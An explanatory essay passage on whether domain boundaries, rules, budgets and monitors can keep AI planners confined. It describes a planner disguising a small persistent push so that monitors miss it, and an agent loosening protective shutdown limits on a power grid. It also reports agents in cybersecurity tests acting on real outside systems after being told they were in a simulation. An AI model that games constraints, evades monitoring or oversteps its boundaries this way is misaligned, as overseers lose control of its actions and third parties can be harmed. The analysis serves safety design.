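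The size of the minimum depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose p is one in a billion, the safety level is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal gives 0.01. (Like the theorem, this last figure uses half a standard deviation above the average.) Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Companies could collect that much information about preferences. For D to reach a terabyte, the value for an arbitrary goal would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about the others. A second version assumes this only for outcomes in different groups. The theorem further assumes that people fix the score before the agent learns about its environment.

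The theorem suggests that a reliable domain boundary would be valuable, and it does not show that such boundaries fail. If a boundary really prevented a planner from affecting anything important outside it, even an arbitrary goal would do little harm there. The gap that D measures would shrink, and the theorem would require much less information.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability can help. They penalise the agent for moving too far from a default behaviour that requires no knowledge of its environment. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences is enough for some level of optimisation to give better results than the default. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level. In practice, developers keep a trained model close to an earlier version of itself or stop its training early. Marklund and colleagues note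 that both methods can be seen as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, and that both also limit how useful it can be.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a conversation in which one speaker attributes the problem to the difficulty of searching for plans, not to the AI that decides or acts. If so, the problem also affects an AI that only prints a plan for people to carry out. The hospital planner might have access only to the schedule, but its best plan could still include a press campaign for the hospital's managers to run. This seems right when no good plan exists inside the domain. But if a simple change to the rota would cut waiting times by a third, a search could easily find that plan first and stop.

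### Rules and monitors

People can try to keep a planner within a boundary by writing the boundary into its task. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), researchers commonly treat safe planning as constrained decision-making, in which a system maximises its expected reward while keeping some expected cost below a limit. The survey warns that systems can game badly specified constraints.

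In the two-variable example, suppose b keeps 99% of its value each tick and the rule says that the planner may not push b by more than 0.01 in any tick. A constant input of 1 obeys the rule at every tick but eventually moves b to 1. A rule that b must stay below 0.2 would prevent this, but only because somebody thought of b. The planner could still push any outside variable that the rule leaves out.

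The survey also mentions budgets for a system's total cost, exposure or use of tools. If the planner may use only 20 units of input in total, counting pushes in either direction, it can't move b by more than 0.2. The same budget protects every other variable with an equally weak link, as long as that variable doesn't amplify pushes by itself, so nobody has to name the variables in advance. But ordinary work with inputs of +1 and −1 also uses up the budget in 20 ticks. The survey says such methods usually make a system more predictable by giving up some independence and performance.

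Monitoring avoids some of this loss, but it matters what people monitor. b has its own disturbances of 0.1 per tick, so someone who watches only b needs about 400 ticks to notice a push of 0.01. By then b has moved 98% of the way to its new average. Someone who watches a could notice much sooner, because 20 random inputs in a row are all +1 only about one time in a million. The planner could disguise the push by choosing +1 three quarters of the time, but this would halve the effect, and the bias would still be obvious after a hundred inputs.

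This comparison makes monitoring look easier than it is, since real work rarely resembles a series of coin tosses. A factory that runs every day is a constant input to the local economy, and nobody finds it suspicious. To recognise a harmful push, people need to know which inputs could accumulate and where.

### Boundaries that a stronger planner could still not cross

The example also gives a rough way to judge a boundary. If b keeps a share r of its value at each tick, the largest lasting shift is

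link × largest possible input / (1 − r).

A domain boundary still holds for a stronger planner if no input the planner could produce on one side would shift the other side enough to matter. The usual size of disturbances across the boundary isn't enough to determine this.

A planner might also change r. In the power-grid example, the agent did this by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which stop faults from building up. If someone weakens whatever brings b back to zero, so that b keeps 99% of its value instead of 90%, the same constant input becomes ten times as effective. Protecting a boundary that depends on a safety mechanism therefore requires protecting that mechanism too.

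| Boundary | What it depends on | How a planner might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Between Earth and Mars for the next three minutes | The speed of light | No known way |
| Between chemistry and atomic nuclei | Energies that differ about a millionfold | Access to a reactor or particle accelerator |
| Between an isolated computer and the internet | The absence of any connection | A person who carries something across, or a mistake in the set-up |
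| Between digital logic and the physics of a chip | Rules about how engineers connect the cells | A design that breaks those rules |
| Between a simulation and the real world | Sometimes only a sentence in the instructions | Any working connection |

Distance is the firmest boundary over short enough periods, because even light takes about three minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest. Over a year, the same distance offers little protection because a spacecraft can make the journey.

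Differences in energy protect well against ordinary disturbance but less well against someone who can build equipment. Because of the gap in bond energies that Simon described, boiling a kettle separates water molecules without breaking them apart. But two electrodes and a couple of household batteries will split water into hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature. The energy gap is a property of water, but whether it works as a boundary depends on the tools available.

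Physical separation has to suit the particular effect it is meant to block. The unexplained interactions in Thompson's circuit were probably between adjacent cells, so more space between the cells might have removed them. A metal enclosure would have blocked the radio signals in Layzell's laboratory but not the disturbances that came through the mains supply.

A boundary that exists only in a description gives no such protection. In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, AI agents acted on real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. The company thinks this would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

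Most domains that people want to give to AI planners have no physical barrier around them. Medicine, energy and politics share people, money and buildings, and are separated mainly by law, habit and the division of work between organisations. Those separations are real patterns, since they help people predict what a hospital or a parliament will do. But a planner working in one domain can still affect others. One that can spend a hospital's budget has many more ways to do this than one that only suggests diagnoses, although both work in medicine. Even the second could move a great deal of money if it advised millions of patients and slightly favoured one company's drug each time, though no single piece of advice would look unusual.
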